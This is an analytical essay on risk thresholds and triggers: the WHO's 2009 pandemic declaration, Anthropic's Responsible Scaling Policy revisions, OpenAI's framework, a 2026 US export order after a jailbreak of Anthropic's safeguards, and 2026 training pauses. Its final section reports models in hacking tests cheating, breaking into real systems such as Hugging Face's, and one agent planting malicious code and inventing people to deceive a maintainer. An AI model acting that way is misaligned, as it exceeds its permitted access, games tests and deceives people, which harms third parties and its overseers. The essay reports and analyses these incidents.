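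The World Health Organization's (WHO) trigger for declaring a flu pandemic measured the wrong thing when a new strain of swine flu appeared in 2009. Its influenza phases were based only on how far a virus had spread, not on how ill it made people. Phase 6, a pandemic, required community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. In May several governments, including those of Britain and Japan, urged the WHO to consider severity before declaring a pandemic. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, declared one on June 11, when there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, and described its severity as moderate.

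Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people. Critics accused the WHO of inventing a pandemic to please drug companies. An independent committee found no evidence of this in 2011, but it criticized the lack of a consistent measure of severity. Researchers later estimated that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, far more than the roughly 18,500 confirmed deaths. Ordering vaccine early was easier to defend than it looked in 2010, because manufacturers needed months to make it and nobody yet knew how deadly the virus was. The mistake was tying such a large response to a condition that did not account for severity. In 2013 the WHO separated its global phases from the decisions of national governments.

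### The first triggers for AI models

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It set capability thresholds, triggers defined by what a model can do, and matched them to groups of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. For example, if a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it with ASL-3, a stricter set of measures against misuse and theft. The policy left the higher levels mostly undefined. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the required level.

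Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies before he joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He thought a company that had publicly called a safeguard necessary would work harder on it to avoid the embarrassment of not having it ready. He also hoped regulators would copy the practices that worked.

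The pledge had exceptions from the beginning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research group GovAI, traces them. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

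OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Staff would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could keep developing it only if it rated high or lower. An internal safety group would make recommendations and executives would decide, but the board could overrule the executives.

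In April 2025 OpenAI simplified the framework. It kept only the high and critical levels, dropped persuasion from the tracked areas and added AI's ability to improve itself. A model at the high level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the critical level needed them during development too. OpenAI also gave itself an exception like Anthropic's. It could lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it first had to judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it had to acknowledge the change publicly.

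In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds and judge its own models, and would face no penalty for ignoring the result.

California changed the last of these conditions with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model past the 10^26 compute threshold. They must publish and follow a framework describing their capability thresholds and safeguards, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within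 30 days.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law requires a lab to stop when a model reaches a particular capability. California's SB 53 can hold a lab to its own framework, but Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

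### A threshold that nobody could rule out

Under Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, staff ran tests chosen in advance. The first revision, described in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), introduced a more flexible approach in which staff had to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If they couldn't, the stricter safeguards would apply. Anthropic also demoted its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing, because it had decided that such abilities, at the level it had first chosen, did not require ASL-3.

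Anthropic admitted several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic considered the lapses a minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, it activated the safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as high-risk in biology, also without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

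To find out whether the precaution had been necessary, Anthropic then supported a large randomized trial in a real laboratory that measured how much its models helped people. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available. More than nine months after the activation, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had strictly required proof before adding the extra safeguards, Opus 4 would have gone without them for that whole period.

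Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) without the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave everyone the same goal. But Anthropic had also made the policy easier to comply with. The list of past changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasonably argued that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse, but the timing made the argument look convenient.

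A trigger can also work while the safeguard it activates fails. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for 11 months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### What to do with a test that is often wrong

Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 safe ones. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

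90/(90 + 180) = 1/3.

Of the 730 models that the test doesn't flag, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.4%.

A company with a strict trigger acts on all 270 flagged models, while a company with a committee reviews each one again before deciding whether to act. Suppose a careful committee finds enough extra evidence to act on 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. A committee under pressure to release might insist on strong proof and act on 40% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones.

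If acting on a safe model causes a loss *C* of 1, and acting on a dangerous one averts a net loss *L*, the net gain is *L* times the number of dangerous models acted on, minus the number of safe models acted on.

| Who decides | Dangerous models acted on | Safe models acted on | Net gain if *L* = 50 | Net gain if *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict trigger | 90 | 180 | 4,320 | 90 |
| Careful committee | 72 | 36 | 3,564 | 180 |
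| Committee under pressure | 36 | 9 | 1,791 | 99 |

When *L* is 50, the strict trigger does best, even though two-thirds of its actions are needless. Classifiers that block questions about weapons plausibly fit this case, because they do little harm compared with an attack. When *L* is 3, the careful committee does twice as well as the trigger, but pressure removes nearly all of its advantage. A long pause may fit this case, because it is a large sacrifice and prevents little if competitors carry on. The trigger and the careful committee do equally well when *L* is 8.

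This assumes the test still distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. If a test flags every model, a flag leaves the probability that a model is dangerous at the initial 10%.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic (2026) called this problem a "zone of ambiguity" when it released version 3.0 of the policy on February 24, 2026. The company had expected to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its staff were often unsure whether a model had crossed one, so the company had a weak case to make to outsiders.

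Anthropic gave two further reasons. The political climate had moved toward competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. For the second, it cited a report by RAND, a research organization, on protecting model weights against the most capable states. RAND's researchers had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

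Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its ASL-3 protections among its own plans but moved security against state-backed theft into the recommendations. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not consider hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some internal models as well as public ones.

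Part of the old pledge survives in an appendix. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic will rarely have such evidence because, as Karnofsky acknowledges, it is hard to know what competitors are using internally.

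Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgment of risk. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, perhaps for years. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments. He also argued that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

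He thought *L* in the calculation above was small, and possibly negative, for a pause by one company. That is a serious argument against the pledge, and someone who believes AI is dangerous could accept it.

### The critics' answers

The news site Semafor described the old policy as a binary trigger. Chris Painter of METR worried that without one, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm, an effect he called "frog-boiling." He welcomed the plans for more transparent reporting but saw the change as further evidence that society was unprepared.

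Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had used the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was a binding commitment. Some had assured him that the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking a promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher, argued that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavorable. He said Anthropic had used the pledge to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate.

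Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He wrote that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment. He still considered the new version an improvement. Mowshowitz was glad Anthropic had admitted the change before it had to break the pledge, but thought the company should now speak of intentions rather than commitments.

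Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more favorable as they studied it. They had already thought a pause was unlikely, and they preferred an open revision to a pledge that Anthropic would not keep. But they worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports. They also thought that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

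Time inconsistency partly explains why Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within about two years, so the pledge was about to become hard to keep. The emergency exception shows that they had already foreseen the problem of reckless competitors in 2023. But they had also learned that their tests were less conclusive than they had hoped, which is the kind of new information that justifies changing a rule. Anthropic had a good case for dropping an open-ended unilateral pause, but a weaker one for not replacing it with a shorter delay.

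### How the research threshold moved

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Safety levels and the pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Arguments about each model instead of fixed tests |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating junior researchers' work and for dramatically faster AI progress |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Sophisticated insiders left out of ASL-3 security |
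| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No general pledge to pause; Risk Reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer definition of faster progress; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrower definition of faster progress |

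On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold based on that capability and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already done some of the work that crossing the lower threshold would have required, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it no longer had to determine whether its models had crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

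The remaining threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, probably because of AI's own contributions to research. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and need only a third as much for the same result. Their effective computing power then grows ninefold (3 × 3). At twice that rate, they make two years of progress in one, and effective computing power grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Under version 3.4, the threshold does not apply if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

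Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, report that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. No measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish that from 2. Still, they report that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

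On November 10 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, which the policy's wording, "observe or expect," allowed. Anthropic had also disclosed that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterward, and that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. Bank regulators had the same trouble with capital ratios. Acting on an expectation avoids the delay, but outsiders can't check the forecast, and Anthropic has not said which models it had in mind.

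### Who measures, what happens in doubt and who may waive

The more serious the consequences of a trigger, the more reason people have to influence the measurement. IndyMac's regulator let it backdate a payment, governments asked the WHO to hold off on declaring phase 6, and Karnofsky felt pressure to find that models were below the threshold. The people who measure a model's abilities should therefore not be the ones who lose money if it crosses a threshold. Anthropic requires an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the company has significantly redacted its Risk Report, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, requests one. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. But METR's experience shows that giving reviewers access is not enough, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version.

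The rule needs a default for inconclusive tests. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a good default for inexpensive safeguards, which staff had to apply unless they could show that a model was safely below the threshold. The same default makes less sense for a long pause, because two out of three flagged models in the example are safe. A company could switch on inexpensive safeguards automatically and delay release for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while outside reviewers look at the evidence. Anything more expensive would require a new decision. A short delay would also be easier to keep to than an open-ended one, because competitors would gain less from it.

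A rule also needs an exception for cases its author did not foresee, and someone who can be trusted to use it. Bank regulators can leave a critically undercapitalized bank open beyond 90 days only if they document their reasons and the deposit insurer, which would pay for a mistake, agrees. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. But the board can change the policy without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first. A waiting period of several months before any weakening of the policy took effect would make it harder to move a threshold just as a model approached it.

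## Claude Mythos and the American export order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026 the American government had no written rule for handling a commercial AI model it considered dangerous. On June 12 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export law, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Officials had known since at least April that models of this kind were coming, but they had not decided how to respond if one was released with a flaw in its safeguards.

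### The model Anthropic held back

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

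Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic did not plan a general release. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before other developers built similar models. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that people could no longer verify and patch them as fast as the model found them.

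Also on April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they arranged the meeting at short notice to make sure the banks were preparing for Mythos and similar models. That Friday, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out." The next week, policymakers at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had "far more questions than answers" about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026).

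The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose and wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On April 17 Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*.

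### What other governments had prepared

Fortune had reported on Mythos less than two weeks before April 7, as SecurityWeek noted, and Anthropic had already been discussing the model's hacking abilities with American officials.

Britain was the best prepared. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had been measuring the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The testers also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. The simulated network had no defenders, so the testers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected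 one. AISI published these results within six days of the announcement, and the government wrote to business leaders two days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*.

Even the British testers underestimated how quickly AI's hacking abilities would grow. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 they estimated these abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. Those rates equal growth of about 2.8 and 5.9 times a year, respectively. Mythos Preview substantially exceeded the faster rate. The timing of this advance was a surprise, though AI's hacking abilities had clearly been improving for years.

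Despite its AI Act, the European Union initially had no access to Mythos. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, and only Germany's agency was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not tested Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* blames a shortage of technical staff more than overregulation. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees, but rigid pay and slow hiring drove candidates away, whereas the British institute could pay above standard rates. The AI Act also gave officials little authority over a model that Anthropic had not put on the European market, and the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency was about to get access on June 1, eight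 weeks after the announcement.

### An executive order with the threshold left blank

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21 but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a version on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the signed version scaled back, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two drafts as nearly identical.

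*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." Developers of such models could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section said that it did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to set the threshold.

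Meanwhile, trust between Anthropic and the security agencies was getting worse. Officials had approved access to Mythos for 111 organizations, many of them foreign, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. According to Washington Post reporting summarized in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The White House said officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the company's access, but a source close to Anthropic said it had cut off the telecom company's access on request, without any threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

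### June 9 to June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block hacking-related requests and pass them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks, since no developer could prevent them all.

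Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Bessent. He did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

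Officials say they spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat." At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's older models stayed available.

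### How a limit on foreigners became a shutdown

Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use the two models. He did not order the company to shut anything down. Under the "deemed export" standard, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. The requirement therefore applied to a Canadian student in Boston and to Anthropic's own foreign engineers as much as to a user in Beijing.

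The standard makes some sense for a laboratory, which knows who its employees are, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe way to keep out foreign users was to block all users.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Lutnick most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials often send such notices to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but they had never sent one this broad. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan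 that the order was "on very shaky legal ground." Congress had not designed the law for models that people use over the internet, and courts have treated published code as protected speech.

### Two accounts of that Friday

The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the government had approved the release and whether Anthropic took Amazon's report seriously. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed people on each side.

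Sacks gave the administration's account on X the next day, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government issued the order "reluctantly." An official told Axios, in *They screwed us*, that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Officials also accused the company of failing to honor the June 2 order. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had first responded that this was "not a real issue." The government may have had another reason to act quickly. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor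 could not establish the basis for the suspicion.

Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to release Fable 5. People close to the company said that it had told officials the release date several times, that nobody warned it of a national security threat before the deadline, and that it never refused to resolve the problem. They said Amodei and his colleagues had argued that the jailbreak was simple and gave users only what they could get from other models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in these conversations.

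Neither side has published a document that would settle whether the government gave approval. A source close to Anthropic first told Axios only that the government "did not object," which is weaker than explicit approval. The complaint about the June 2 order is also weak, because officials had not yet written the voluntary framework on June 9, so a company could hardly have broken it.

In both the officials' account and Anthropic's, the company disputed how serious the flaw was and did not withdraw the model by the deadline. Officials call this a refusal, while Anthropic considers it a technical disagreement.

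Later evidence on the technical question mostly favors Anthropic. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that older and weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report, so this evidence is not independent. But officials offered no public evidence to the contrary while the order was in force. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that the safeguards had been extraordinarily strong even before the fix.

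None of this was clear to officials on the Friday afternoon. For two months Anthropic had told them that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and now it wanted them to accept within hours that a flaw in the safeguards was harmless. Its first public statement also left out the exploit code. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) includes a remark by the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

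Some critics suspected the administration of punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute, which Sacks denied. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about security. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, at the administration's request. That suggests the security worry was at least partly genuine, though the administration had given Anthropic an order rather than a request.

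### The settlement

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday, June 16. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The negotiations went better once Amodei had stepped back and Tom Brown, an Anthropic cofounder, was meeting Lutnick, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

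On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its users one by one. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, to supply staff and computing power for joint research, and to help write a voluntary industry standard. Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the two sides were otherwise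 back where they had started. Much of what Anthropic promised extended work it was already doing with the government, and the two could have negotiated it with the models online.

### Was the order proportionate?

A temporary suspension was easier to justify than the one that followed. Suppose each day offline costs 1 unit, and going offline averts a net loss of 50 if the danger is real. A two-day suspension, in which CAISI could have tried the technique on Fable 5 and on several older models, is worthwhile if the probability of real danger is above

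2/(2 + 50) ≈ 4%.

For 18 days the threshold is

18/(18 + 50) ≈ 26%.

Officials had a report from a trusted company, and the NSA was already alarmed, so they could reasonably have put the probability above 4% on June 12. Keeping it above 26% for long seems much harder to justify, because the central question was whether weaker models could do the same thing, and testers could answer that quickly. If those models could, the avertable loss was also far below 50, since an attacker locked out of Fable 5 would use one of them instead.

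The order did more harm because it cut off allies along with adversaries, and Anthropic already barred access from China. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call" about depending on foreign technology. In 2025, the administration had repealed a Biden-era rule on AI exports on the grounds that it burdened American companies. An Axios article attributed the choice of a "blunt instrument" to haste and clashing personalities.

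The government also learned of the flaw largely by luck. If Jassy had not had a call with the White House that Thursday, Bessent might have heard about it days later or never. Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Even if so, officials were relying on one of Anthropic's largest investors for a judgment that their own testers were equipped to make.

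On the evidence available at the time, the administration did too little in April and May and too much in June. It had nine weeks between the bank meeting and the release of Fable 5 to decide what would count as a dangerous flaw and who would check. In Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise with the hijacked Learjet, everyone could similarly picture the danger, but nobody had a procedure for responding to it.

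### What a written rule would have changed

The June 2 order would not have settled the matter even if its threshold had been ready. It concerned early access to powerful models, and Anthropic had already let the government test Fable 5's safeguards. The order did not address flaws found after release.

A rule for that case would need a measure of severity. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on taking users beyond existing tools, and a government using the scale would probably have asked for a fix and left the model online. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the NSA might have written a stricter one. A rule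 requiring withdrawal after any successful jailbreak would have been worse than improvising, because it would eventually have taken every lab's models offline.

Other parts of a rule depend less on who writes it. A rule could require companies that find a serious jailbreak to report it to CAISI as well as to the developer. It could also require the government to show the developer its evidence, and a suspension could expire after a few days unless testers confirmed the danger. Congress could also let officials suspend a model directly, so that they would not have to use a law about foreigners. Anthropic said in its statement of June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The accord that Anthropic and other companies signed with the White House that autumn was voluntary.

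An unwritten rule emerged in June. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming mandatory preclearance. The official did not say how anyone would measure that level. A person familiar with the matter called the rule "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would comply.

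## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its training that month and again in September. Anthropic also paused some training after finding that its models had broken into real systems. OpenAI had a written policy that called for some of these steps, but others were reactions to recent events.

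| Company | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on new models intended for release | Two weeks from late July | Training resumed with stricter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | OpenAI decided that its new requirements were in place |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, mostly over by August 31 | Most work resumed with new monitors |
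| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | About 11 days, to October 1 | Training resumed without internet access |

### What the labs disclosed

OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. It stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company published that account on August 18, after the two-week pause had ended. Work on customer products had continued throughout.

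The models had been trying to cheat on the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blamed this partly on earlier training that had rewarded similar behavior and partly on tasks that seemed impossible, because the models kept looking for answers instead of giving up. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported that three of its models had compromised three organizations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

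On August 4 Britain's AISI reported another incident. Its testers had recorded 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The code was rejected, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking.

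Anthropic disclosed its pause on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks, still needed manual review or a better monitor. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted that statement with OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by August 31, so it had probably begun before Anthropic made the statement.

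### The written trigger and the shock

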